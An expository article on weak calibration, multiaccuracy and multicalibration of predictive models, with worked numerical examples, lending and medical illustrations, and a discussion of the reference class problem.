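# Weak calibration and conditional calibration: when a model's predictions match the average outcome of each group

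## Groups, conditional means and the best prediction

Weak calibration is defined for a particular way of sorting cases into groups. Roughly, a predictive model is weakly calibrated if its predictions and the actual outcomes have the same average within every group, and if a further condition on products of predictions and outcomes holds. Conditional calibration is stricter, requiring the average outcome to equal the prediction among cases that share both a group and a prediction. Both are variants of classical calibration, the standard for weather forecasts under which it rains on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

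Weak calibration is useful because predictions are available immediately, while outcomes can take years. If a lender's model is weakly calibrated over age bands, the average of its predictions within a band gives that band's default rate before any borrower has had time to default. Without weak calibration, that average may differ from the actual default rate. Explaining why requires a little probability, mostly about the conditional mean.

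### The conditional mean

Let X be the facts about a case that the model receives as inputs, and let Y be the outcome. The model is a function h, so its prediction is h(X). The grouping variable W records which group the case belongs to. *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (Hardt and Kim, 2022) uses the same letters. In one of its examples, X is a person's educational, personal and financial history, Y is their income ten years later, and W is something from further back, such as their household's income when they were a child.

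E[Y], the mean or expectation of Y, is the average of Y over the whole population. The conditional mean E[Y | W = w] is the average of Y over the cases in group w, and the bar is read as "given". E[Y | W], with no particular w, is the rule that assigns to each case the mean of its own group. When the outcome is yes or no, written as 1 or 0, its mean is the share of yeses, so a conditional mean is the probability of a yes within a group.

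*Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of Hansen's *Econometrics*, gives an example using American wage earners in 2009. The conditional means of the logarithm of the hourly wage given gender were 3.05 for men and 2.81 for women. Splitting the workers by race as well, into three categories, gives six conditional means, ranging from 3.07 for white men to 2.73 for Black women. A conditional mean describes the cases that share some piece of information, but Hansen notes that it doesn't explain why groups differ.

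Conditional means matter for prediction because of the way people usually score predictions. Suppose a forecaster must give a single number c for every case, and the score is the squared difference between c and the outcome, averaged over cases. This is the expected squared error. Two lines of algebra find the best c:

E[(Y − c)²] = c² − 2c·E[Y] + E[Y²]

= (c − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) is the variance, E[Y²] − E[Y]², which measures how widely the outcomes spread around their mean. The forecaster cannot change it. The other term is zero when c equals E[Y] and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best choice. The notes for CS 70 (2025), a Berkeley course, derive the same answer from the first line, which is a parabola in c with its lowest point at the mean.

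The same algebra applies within a group when every E is an average over that group. The number chosen for one group has no effect on the error in another, so the best rule that uses W alone predicts each group's mean. A prediction that misses the group mean by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected squared error in that group.

Under zero-one loss, which counts a wrong yes-or-no call as 1 and a correct call as 0, Hardt and Kim's best prediction for a group is its most common outcome. A group with a 10% default rate and a group with a 40% default rate then get the same prediction, "no default". Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean, so the two groups get different predictions, 10% and 40%. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) describes a family of losses, including squared error, that have the conditional mean as their unique minimiser, and notes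 that statisticians typically fit regression models with one of them.

### Averages of averages

Conditional means at different levels of detail fit together in a simple way. Take the averages for small cells, average those within a larger cell, weighting each by its size, and the result is the average for the larger cell. Probability textbooks call this the tower property or the law of iterated expectations. Hansen's wage figures show it in action. Of the men, 84% are white, 8% are Black and 8% belong to the third category, and

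3.07 × 0.84 + 2.86 × 0.08 + 3.03 × 0.08 = 3.05,

which is the mean for men. One level up, men make up 57% of the workers and women 43%, and 3.05 × 0.57 + 2.81 × 0.43 gives 2.95, the mean for everybody. Hansen's phrase for the rule is "The smaller information set wins": average over race, and only what gender reveals is left.

The population mean is the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of the population. Gatti gives an example with three groups whose mean outcomes are 2, 6 and 10. The first group makes up half the population and the others a quarter each, so the population mean is 5, whereas the unweighted average is 6. Merging the two smaller groups first gives a group with mean 8 that makes up half the population. Half of 2 plus half of 8 is again 5, so the order of merging makes no difference.

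For a model and a grouping, the property takes this form:

E[ E[Y | X] | W ] = E[Y | W], provided that X determines W.

All white men are men, so the finer cell lies wholly inside the coarser one and the averaging works automatically. The proviso matters for a model because two cases with identical inputs can belong to different groups, and then the tower property alone doesn't guarantee the equation.

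### Two best predictions, and a standard population

There are therefore two "best predictions" in play, and much confusion comes from running them together. E[Y | X] is the Bayes-optimal prediction given the inputs: no other function of X has a lower expected squared error. E[Y | W] is the Bayes-optimal prediction given the group, the best available to someone who knows the group and nothing else. (The label "Bayes-optimal" means only that the expected loss is as low as the stated information allows.)

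When the inputs X determine the group, the Bayes-optimal prediction given X is at least as good as the one given the group. Hardt and Kim argue that this is because one could work out the group from X and then predict the group mean. When the inputs do not determine the group, either prediction may have the lower error.

A small invented population with two equally large groups, A and B, illustrates the difference. Each group contains two equally common types, and the outcome is yes or no.

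| Group | Type | Share of population | Chance of the outcome | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A | high | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | low | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | high | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The overall mean is 0.55. Suppose the inputs identify a case's group and type and contain nothing else that helps predict the outcome. Then E[Y | X] is the chance in the fourth column, and E[Y | W] is the group mean in the fifth.

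A yes-or-no outcome with chance p has variance p(1 − p), which by the algebra above is the expected squared error of predicting p. We can use this to quickly compute the errors of three forecasters who have different amounts of information and each make the best prediction they can with it.

| Prediction | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 for every case | 0.55 × 0.45 | 0.2475 |
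| The group mean, 0.4 or 0.7 | (0.24 + 0.21) / 2 | 0.225 |
| The type's own chance | (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 4 | 0.185 |

Both group means lie 0.15 from the overall mean, so the drop from the first row to the second is 0.15² = 0.0225. Both types in each group lie 0.2 from their group mean, so the drop from the second row to the third is 0.2² = 0.04. Hansen gives the general rule that the total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. A related theorem in the same chapter shows that extra information never raises the expected squared error if the forecaster uses it in the best way.

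Even the best prediction from the inputs still has a squared error of 0.185, about three quarters of the error from always predicting the overall mean. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the same split for any predictor. Its squared error is its average squared distance from E[Y | X] plus a variance that no predictor based on X can reduce. An analyst with data can measure only the sum, so a measured error of 0.225 could come from a model that ignores the types in this population and could reduce its error by 0.04, or from a perfect model of a noisier population.

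Nobody observes E[Y | X] directly. Each case has only one outcome, and with dozens of input fields the same combination of values may never recur. A group mean is much easier to estimate. Given a few thousand cases with known outcomes and groups, an analyst can average the outcomes in each group, and the result will be close to the true mean if the groups are reasonably large.

The correct average for a person depends on the information used. For someone of the low type in group A, the value in the table is 0.2, the group mean is 0.4, and the population mean is 0.55, and each is correct for the information behind it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on information in this way, including the ones that look objective. His medical example is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina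 Jolie. The figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who used another category might have arrived at another number. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also a deeper, objective chance. The argument here doesn't depend on the answer, because even E[Y | X] changes when someone adds a field to the inputs.

### Groups that nobody can see

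So far, the group each case belongs to has been recorded. Often it is not, and the group is then called latent, a term that covers two quite different kinds of missing information.

One is that the inputs X may not contain enough information to identify the group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), a work on methods that put a range around each prediction, includes a simulation of this case. Each group had its own effect on the outcome that could not be inferred from the inputs. The method's ranges became narrower once it received a few outcomes from the group in question. The improvement was essentially the same when the exact E[Y | X] replaced the fitted model, so the early outcomes were not just making up for a poor model. They provided information about the group that no model could have obtained from the inputs.

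The other is information missing from the analyst's data. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) discusses fair-lending audits in the United States, where the borrower's race is often missing from the loan data. Regulators then use the borrower's surname and location to estimate the probability that the borrower belongs to each racial group. Kurbucz describes race in such cases as "administratively missing rather than unknowable". The borrower knows it, and it is requested in other data collections.

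Either gap can occur without the other. A hospital may know which ward each patient is on but not give the model that information. Conversely, Hardt and Kim point out that deleting a background variable from the inputs often fails to remove it, since the remaining fields encode it. A model may therefore in effect have access to a group for which the analyst has no column. If the inputs do not reveal the group, even the Bayes-optimal prediction given those inputs may differ on average from the group's average outcome. If only the analyst's record is missing, the model may match every group mean perfectly, but this is difficult to verify.

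A model need not return either of the two best predictions, but an analyst who knows the groups can always average its outputs within each one. That average, E[h(X) | W = w], is itself a conditional mean. It is the best single guess at the model's output for a case from group w, and computing it requires no outcome data. In the standard population, a model that returns each type's true chance averages 0.4 in group A and 0.7 in group B, as the tower property requires. A model that swaps the two types' chances within each group returns 0.6 for the low type and 0.2 for the high type in A, and 0.9 and 0.5 in B. It has the same two averages, although its output differs from the true chance by 0.4 in every case.

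## What weak calibration requires and why it gives the group mean

Weak calibration has two conditions, one about averages and one about products. In the standard population, the model that returns the true chances meets both, while the model that swaps them within each group meets only the condition about averages.

Hardt and Kim state the definition for a model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. The model h is weakly calibrated to Y over W if, in every group,

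E[h(X) | W] = E[Y | W] (the mean condition)

E[Y h(X) | W] = E[h(X)² | W] (the product condition)

The left side of the product condition is the average, over the group, of each case's outcome multiplied by its prediction. When outcomes are yes or no, the no cases contribute zero, so only the predictions for the yes cases add to the total being averaged. The right side is the average squared prediction over the group.

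Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) had introduced essentially the same pair of equations in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, as one of a series of increasingly strict conditions. They rearrange the product condition as E[h(X)(Y − h(X)) | W] = 0 and call this condition "degree 2" because the prediction enters squared. Their version allows a small tolerance and covers a collection of groups that may overlap, whereas Hardt and Kim require exact equality and give each case one value of W.

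### Why averaging within a group works

Hardt and Kim's Proposition 3 concerns two forecasters who know only a case's group. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the model's output. If the model is weakly calibrated, both should give the same number.

The proof is short. Under squared error, the best prediction of any quantity is its mean, so the first forecaster should answer E[Y | W]. The model's output is also just a number attached to each case, so the same algebra applies to it, and the second forecaster should answer E[h(X) | W]. Putting these together:

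best prediction of Y from W = E[Y | W]

= E[h(X) | W], by the mean condition

= best prediction of h(X) from W.

The mean condition is enough for this result. A model that meets it but not the product condition, such as the swapped model, still gives the group means.

For squared error, then, the proposition nearly restates the mean condition. It lets a lender read default rates off the model's predictions, but the predictions alone can't establish that the mean condition holds, so the lender needs other evidence for it.

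A weakly calibrated model's *average* prediction within a group equals the group mean, but its prediction for a single case usually doesn't. For example, the model with the true chances returns 0.2 or 0.6 for cases in group A, and never the group mean of 0.4. Likewise, one borrower's score can be far from the default rate of the borrower's age band, however well calibrated the model is. Every prediction equals the group mean only when the model gives everyone in the group the same number.

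A model that predicts the group's average outcome for every member is weakly calibrated, so weak calibration guarantees little about individuals. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a lender that assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying. These predictions are right on average, but they put members who are well able to repay at a disadvantage.

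For the same reason, weak calibration doesn't make a model Bayes-optimal given the inputs. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes this point about classical calibration, which is necessary for Bayes-optimality but not sufficient. When the inputs determine the group, weak calibration is also necessary but not sufficient, because E[Y | X] satisfies both kinds of calibration and so do many worse models.

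The mean condition excludes models that ignore differences between groups. Suppose a model of the standard population returns 0.35 for every low type and 0.75 for every high type, regardless of group. Its average is 0.55 in both groups, while the group means are 0.4 and 0.7. Hardt and Kim call a model like this, whose predictions are statistically independent of W, a pure forward predictor. Such a model has the same average prediction in every group, so it fails the condition whenever the group means differ. If W is a sensitive attribute such as race, this independence is the fairness requirement called demographic parity. A lender's model therefore can't satisfy both demographic parity and weak calibration over race when default rates differ by race. Hardt and Kim note that this is a special case of earlier results on conflicts between calibration and parity.

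### What the product condition adds

The swapped model fails the product condition. In group A it gives 0.6 to the low type, whose chance is 0.2, and 0.2 to the high type, whose chance is 0.6. The prediction times the chance is 0.12 for both types, so E[Y h(X)] is 0.12. The squared predictions are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20.

| Model | Group | Average prediction | E[Y h(X)] | E[h(X)²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
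| True chances | A | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True chances | B | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Group mean for everyone | A | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Group mean for everyone | B | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Swapped | A | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Swapped | B | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The mean condition alone does not rule out the swapped model, which predicts worse than a constant. Each of its predictions is 0.4 away from the true chance, which adds 0.16 to the unavoidable squared error of 0.185, for a total of 0.345. Predicting 0.55 every time gives a squared error of 0.2475.

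One way to understand the two conditions is to ask whether a crude correction would improve the model within a group. The first correction is a shift. If a group's average prediction is too low by b, adding b to every prediction in the group lowers the expected squared error by b². Under the mean condition b is zero and a shift gains nothing. The second correction is a stretch, multiplying every prediction in the group by some factor t:

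E[(Y − t·h(X))² | W] = E[Y² | W] − 2t·E[Y h(X) | W] + t²·E[h(X)² | W]

This is a parabola in t, and its lowest point is at E[Y h(X) | W] / E[h(X)² | W]. That ratio is 1 exactly when the product condition holds. For the swapped model in group A it is 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.6, so cutting all of the group's predictions by 40% would lower the squared error. (It would also spoil the average. With a shift and a stretch together, the best correction flips the predictions around 0.4 and restores the true chances.)

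This helps to explain Hardt and Kim's remark that loss minimisation implies weak calibration. If training has already found the best shift and stretch in every group, both conditions hold. A low loss is not enough, though. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each input is a string of random bits and the outcome is yes when the number of ones is odd. The model predicts 1 for odd strings, which is correct, and 1/2 for even strings, where the outcome is always no. No single bit helps to predict the outcome, so this model easily beats any rule based on one bit. Its predictions are also never further from the truth than a constant prediction of 1/2. Yet its average prediction is 0.75 when half the outcomes are yes, so it fails the mean condition even for the population as a whole. Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction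 would halve its squared error, from 0.125 to 0.0625.

In group A, only two models that give one number to each type meet both conditions. The mean condition requires such a model to return 0.4 − d for the low type and 0.4 + d for the high type, for some d, positive or negative. The other condition requires E[Y h(X)], which is 0.16 + 0.2d, to equal E[h(X)²], which is 0.16 + d². They are equal only when d is 0 or 0.2. The model returns the group mean when d is 0 and the true chances when d is 0.2.

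The product condition is weaker than this suggests. Suppose a group has three equally common types, whose chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.35, 0.65 and 0.5 for them, respectively. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5, and E[Y h(X)] and E[h(X)²] are both 0.265, so the model is weakly calibrated. But all three predictions are wrong, and the model ranks the middle type above the type with the highest chance. It isn't calibrated in the classical sense either, because the outcome occurs in 80% of the cases where it predicts 0.5.

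### A limit on how spread out the predictions can be

A natural stronger condition would require the predictions to vary as much as the true chances do, so that E[h(X)² | W] equals the average square of E[Y | X] in each group. Gopalan and colleagues explain that no amount of ordinary data allows a direct comparison, because the analyst sees only outcomes, not the chances behind them, and squaring a yes-or-no outcome leaves it unchanged. An analyst can check the product condition, which needs only predictions and outcomes, and it implies an inequality about the unseen chances.

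The derivation takes three steps and assumes that X determines W. In it, m stands for E[Y | X], the true chance given the inputs, and h stands for h(X).

First, cases with the same inputs share a prediction and a group, so averaging their outcomes before multiplying by the prediction doesn't change the result. This is the tower property, and it gives E[Y h | W] = E[m h | W].

Second, the product condition turns this into E[m h | W] = E[h² | W].

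Third, an average of squares can't be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(m − h)² | W] = E[m² | W] − 2·E[m h | W] + E[h² | W] = E[m² | W] − E[h² | W].

Hence E[h² | W] ≤ E[m² | W]. Under the mean condition, m and h also have the same average in each group, so the variance of the predictions within a group is at most the variance of the true chances. Gopalan and colleagues prove the same bound with Hölder's inequality, which also covers cubes and higher powers under the stricter conditions in their hierarchy.

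If all members of a group have the same chance, the true chances have no variance, so a weakly calibrated model must give everyone the same prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a model that breaks this rule. Everyone in the group has a chance of 1/2, but the model predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is right, but the model fails the product condition because E[Y h] is 0.25 and E[h²] is 0.5.

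Gopalan and colleagues give another example of overconfidence. Half of a population has a 70% chance of the outcome and the other half has a 30% chance, and a model predicts 1 for everyone in the first half and 0 for everyone in the second. With the whole population as a single group, the average prediction is 0.5, which matches the average outcome, but E[Y h] is 0.35 and E[h²] is 0.5. The bound is 0.29.

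On some common measures, this overconfident model looks better than the true chances. Its generalised false positive rate, the average prediction among cases without the outcome, is 0.3, while the true chances average 0.42 (lower is better). Among cases with the outcome, the model's average prediction is 0.7, while the true chances average 0.58 (higher is better). Gopalan and colleagues print 0.58 as the false positive rate for the true chances, but the correct figure is 0.42.

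A model can stay within the bound without being weakly calibrated. The swapped model has E[h²] = 0.20 in group A, the same value as for the true chances, because it uses the same two numbers. When both conditions hold, the covariance between predictions and outcomes within a group equals the variance of the predictions, so it is never negative. In the swapped model the covariance is −0.04 in each group, so the two conditions can't both hold.

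With real data the equations hold only approximately, and the guarantee is much weaker for small groups. Gopalan and colleagues let the product condition fail by up to α, averaged over the whole population with non-members counting as zero. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, this loosens the bound on E[h²] by 2α/s. With α = 0.001, the bound loosens by 0.02 for a group with a tenth of the population. For a group with 0.2% of the population it loosens by 1, so the bound has no effect, because a squared prediction never exceeds 1.

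The first step of the derivation required X to determine W. If X doesn't determine W, we can only average outcomes over cases with the same inputs and group, and the limit becomes the average of the square of E[Y | X, W]. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* calls E[Y | X, W] the subgroup Bayes-optimal model.

### The mean condition for many groups at once

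One grouping is rarely enough. A lender might want correct averages by age, by region, and by age within region, and these groups overlap. Multiaccuracy is the mean condition, up to a tolerance, for every group in a chosen collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea under the name "multi-AE", where AE stands for accurate in expectation. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, gave it the name that stuck. In the letters used here, a model is multiaccurate if

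|E[c(X)(Y − h(X))]| ≤ α for every c in the collection,

where c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The definition also allows values in between and negative ones, so c can be any bounded test that an auditor might run on the model's errors.

Kim and colleagues require this only for groups that a learning algorithm can pick out. Their example is every group that a combination of four attributes describes, such as race, gender and two others. They treat the outcome as a fixed function of the inputs, so a model with no bias on any conceivable group would have to reproduce that function exactly, and nobody can learn it from a small sample.

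Papers define the tolerance α differently. In the formula above, non-members count as zero, so the gap between average prediction and average outcome within a group that makes up a share s of the population can be as large as α/s. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a gap of α in every group regardless of size, although their learning algorithm assumes that no group is too small. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) allows α/√s, which scales with the error in estimating a group's average from a sample. For α = 0.001 and a group with 1% of the population, the permitted gaps are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.01 respectively, so a claim that a model is multiaccurate with tolerance 0.001 is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

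*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric interpretation of multiaccuracy. If a model is exactly multiaccurate, the weighted sum of group memberships that best approximates its predictions is also the one that best approximates the true chances. No weighted sum of group memberships can therefore distinguish the predictions from the true chances.

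That allows a lot of error. Suppose two clinics have twelve patients each, and nine in the first and three in the second have a disease.

| Clinic | Prediction | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| First | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The average prediction is 9/12 in the first clinic and 3/12 in the second, which matches the share of patients with the disease in each. But of the twelve patients with a prediction of 1, six have the disease, and the same is true of the twelve with a prediction of 0. A doctor who sees only the prediction can therefore do no better than chance, even though knowing only the clinic is enough to guess right 75% of the time.

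Casacuberta and colleagues prove that failures of this kind occur for a wide range of collections. A rule in the collection can be right 75% of the time while no way of processing a multiaccurate model's predictions does better than chance. Above 75%, multiaccuracy guarantees better than chance. If some rule in the collection is right 90% of the time, for example, rounding the model's predictions to yes or no is right at least 80% of the time. Adding classical calibration over the whole population raises this guarantee to 90% and takes little extra work. Casacuberta and colleagues call multiaccuracy by itself "rather weak", which seems fair.

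A richer collection of tests can also limit the model's error rate within a subgroup. Kim and colleagues show that if one of the tests nearly reproduces the outcomes within a subgroup and is close to zero outside it, a multiaccurate model's error rate in that subgroup is at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where τ is the test's average distance from the outcomes and γ is a lower limit on the subgroup's share of the population. With α and τ both 0.005 and a subgroup of 20%, the error rate is at most 10%. But someone has to put such a test into the collection before knowing the outcomes.

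Multiaccuracy is the weakest condition in Gopalan and colleagues' hierarchy. Each condition requires the error Y − h(X), multiplied by some function of the prediction, to average near zero in every group. For multiaccuracy, the function is the constant 1. Degree 2 adds the prediction itself, which gives the product condition, and degree 3 adds its square. Multicalibration is the strongest condition. Its function picks out cases whose predictions fall in one narrow interval, so the average outcome has to be close to the average prediction at each level of prediction in each group.

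### Models that answer only yes or no

Some models return a decision rather than a probability. Under zero-one loss, the best prediction for a group is its most common outcome, and Hardt and Kim replace weak calibration with a condition they call confidence. Let g*(W) be the most common outcome in a case's group. A classifier is confident if

Pr[h(X) = g*(W)] ≥ Pr[Y = g*(W)].

The classifier gives each group's majority answer at least as often as that answer is correct, so its most common output in each group is also the group's most common outcome.

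To prove it, take a group where most outcomes are yes. Confidence within that group means the classifier outputs yes at least as often as the true outcome is yes. That is more than half the time, so yes is also its most common output. The argument for no is the same.

This proof needs the inequality to hold in every group, but the definition as Hardt and Kim print it compares two averages over all groups, which isn't enough. In the standard population, 60% of outcomes in A are no and 70% in B are yes, so the right side of the inequality is 0.65. Suppose a classifier says no to everyone in A and yes to 40% of B, picked by some irrelevant input. It gives the majority answer for all of A and 40% of B, an average of 0.70, so it satisfies the printed definition. But its most common output in B is no, while the most common outcome there is yes. Anyone checking the condition should do so group by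 group, which shows that this classifier fails in B because the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.70.

Confidence has the opposite effect from the product condition. Weak calibration limits how much predictions can exaggerate, but a classifier that exaggerates as much as possible, answering no for all of A and yes for all of B, is confident in every group. Hardt and Kim point out that classifiers are usually overconfident in practice, so confidence is often easy to achieve. But it guarantees little about the group mean, since this classifier answers yes for 0% of A and 100% of B, when the true rates are 40% and 70%.

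## Choosing the groups, and what happens when the inputs do not reveal them

Whether a model is weakly calibrated depends on the groups, so choosing W comes first. A lender's model can have the right average in every age band but the wrong one in every region. The choice also limits what the lender can conclude. If the average is right in every age band, it is also right in any group made by combining whole bands, but it may be wrong in smaller groups within a band.

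### Merging and splitting groups

Suppose a model is weakly calibrated over fine groups W, and an analyst merges some of them into coarser groups V. Each fine group lies inside one coarse group, so the tower property and the mean condition give

E[h(X) | V] = E[ E[h(X) | W] | V ] = E[ E[Y | W] | V ] = E[Y | V].

The product condition carries over in the same way:

E[Y h(X) | V] = E[ E[Y h(X) | W] | V ] = E[ E[h(X)² | W] | V ] = E[h(X)² | V].

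The model is therefore weakly calibrated over any groups formed by merging the fine ones, including the single group that contains the whole population. If the model's average predictions for the fine groups are slightly off, the gap in a merged group is the weighted average of the gaps in its parts, so it is no larger than the largest of those gaps.

Splitting a group, by contrast, can break weak calibration. In the standard population, a model that predicts 0.4 for everyone in A and 0.7 for everyone in B is weakly calibrated over the two groups. But if we split A into its types, the prediction of 0.4 is 0.2 too high for the low type and 0.2 too low for the high type. The product condition fails too, since E[Y h(X)] is 0.08 for the low type and 0.24 for the high type, while E[h(X)²] is 0.16 for both. These errors cancel when we average over A.

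Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors of this kind in a model they had calibrated by topic. The model estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Among answers on computer security with a confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. They then split these answers by the language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Where this text included several plausible answers, the average confidence was 75.6%, but only 50.0% of the final answers were correct. For the other 53 answers, the average confidence was 76.4% and 90.6% were correct. These percentages imply that the first group had 34 answers, 17 of them correct. That is a small sample, and the example is one of many combinations of topic and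 confidence range, but a gap of 25 points is about three standard errors.

The rule about merging applies to groups that don't overlap. Consider this model of the standard population:

| Group and type | Chance of the outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A, high | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B, low | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B, high | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The model's average prediction is correct for A, B, all low types and all high types, but every individual prediction is off by 0.1. For cases that are in A, of the low type, or both, the average prediction is 0.4 instead of the correct 0.433. Anyone who needs a correct average for an intersection or union of overlapping groups has to add it to the list as a separate group.

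Finer groups guarantee more, but the amount of data limits how fine they can be. With 10,000 cases in 1,000 groups, each group has about ten cases. If a group's true mean is 0.4, its observed share of yeses has a standard error of 0.15, so an analyst could hardly tell that group from one with a mean of 0.55.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long debated which group to use when assigning a probability to a single case. John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, which may have different frequencies of the outcome. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

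The advice does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, suppose the available statistics cover groups and types but not their combinations. The mean is 0.4 for group A and 0.75 for high types. The true chance for a high type in group A is 0.6, but it is different in other populations with the same two means. Reichenbach thought such cases had no formal solution and that one could only gather data on the overlap.

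In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the problem affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. If he is right, treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the choice of reference class.

Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes two ways of relating groups to individuals. The first tries to derive each person's risk from group frequencies. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) quotes his objection that a risk computed this way "will depend on the choice of background variables". The second starts from predictions for individuals and checks them against group averages, as weak calibration does. This avoids having to pick one correct group for each person, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*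 (2022) notes that two models can fit the data equally well on a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about many individuals.

This problem occurs in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid risk models built on different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. Stern concludes that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population. Similarly, in the standard population, a model that predicts the group mean predicts 0.4 for a high type in A, while a model that predicts the type mean predicts 0.75 for the same person. Each model is weakly calibrated over its own grouping.

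The choice of groups also affects what a calibrated score means. The philosopher Brian Hedden says that without calibration within groups, the same risk score would correspond to different probabilities for members of different groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this assumes the groups used for calibration are the right reference classes. The objection seems correct. The model that predicts 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B is calibrated within both groups, but its score of 0.4 corresponds to a chance of 0.2 for low types and 0.6 for high types.

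In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) separate the traditional problem of estimating one person's probability from the problem of predicting for many people at once, and argue that scale reduces the difficulty. For example, the two conflicting models disagree by 0.35 about every high type in A, so at least one of them must be off by 0.175 or more on average for those people. With enough such people, an analyst can find their average outcome, 0.6, and correct both models, which isn't possible with a single patient who has two conflicting risk scores.

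An analyst still has to choose which groups to start with. To find out how much of a model's accuracy comes from people's backgrounds, Hardt and Kim propose putting into W the variables that were settled before the individual acted, such as place of birth and parents' education, and leaving out those that the individual can directly influence. The distinction comes from theories of equality of opportunity. Ronald Dworkin and John Roemer both separate what people are responsible for from circumstances beyond their control, and Hardt and Kim use timing to approximate that separation.

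Hardt and Kim doubt that timing is a good enough approximation. Race, gender and a person's own education concern the individual in the present, but they are also products of society, so "Time alone is therefore an imperfect guiding principle". Their experiments illustrate the difficulty. With a US Census Bureau survey, they count education and marital status as background. With COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, they include prior convictions. A conviction predates the prediction, but it was hardly settled before the person acted. They conclude that the choice of W isn't purely technical and is open to debate for each prediction task.

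Other purposes require other groups. Fedorova and colleagues call a group "externally important" when calibration on it is a requirement in its own right, as it might be for medical questions put to a chatbot. Similarly, a lender that will publish expected default rates by region needs to include region in W, whether or not region is a matter of background. A practical starting point is to list the groups whose averages someone will rely on.

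### Whether more groups bring a model closer to the best prediction

An analyst might add groups beyond those that someone needs, hoping to make the model more accurate. This works in the extreme case where each combination of input values is its own group, because the mean condition then requires h(X) to equal E[Y | X].

Calibrating a model on a large number of groups can achieve very little. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicting the population mean for everybody is approximately multicalibrated even over a very large number of randomly chosen groups. A random group has nearly the same average outcome as the population, so checking its average can't reveal that a model ignores the inputs.

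They go on to prove exactly which collections are rich enough. As with multiaccuracy, the collection can contain any function c of the inputs, not only indicators of group membership. It must also contain a·c + b whenever it contains c, for all constants a and b. A model is multicalibrated over the collection if, at every value v that it predicts,

E[c(X)(Y − v) | h(X) = v] = 0 for every c in the collection.

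Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that every model multicalibrated over the collection is Bayes-optimal given the inputs if and only if the collection meets a "weak learning condition". The condition is that, for any set S of inputs with positive probability, if E[Y | X] has a lower squared error on S than the best constant, then some c in the collection does too, even if only slightly. The name comes from boosting algorithms, which combine rules that are slightly better than trivial into an accurate one.

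To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that a multicalibrated model is not Bayes-optimal given the inputs. Then for some v, E[Y | X] has a lower error than the model on the set S of inputs where the model predicts v. Because the collection contains the constants, the model is calibrated. So v is the mean outcome on S, which makes it the best constant there. By the weak learning condition, some c has a lower error than v on S. Expanding the squares gives

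(Y − v)² − (Y − c(X))² = 2(c(X) − v)(Y − v) − (c(X) − v)².

The left side has a positive average on S, so the product (c(X) − v)(Y − v) does too. Since Y − v averages zero on S, c(X)(Y − v) must also have a positive average there, which contradicts multicalibration.

Conversely, suppose the condition fails on some S, so that E[Y | X] beats the best constant there but nothing in the collection does. Then a model that predicts the mean of S for every case in S and E[Y | X] everywhere else is multicalibrated over the collection but not Bayes-optimal given the inputs. In the standard population, this happens if the collection contains only functions of the group. These functions are constant on A, so a model that predicts 0.4 for all of A and the true chances in B is multicalibrated, but its squared error is 0.02 above the minimum.

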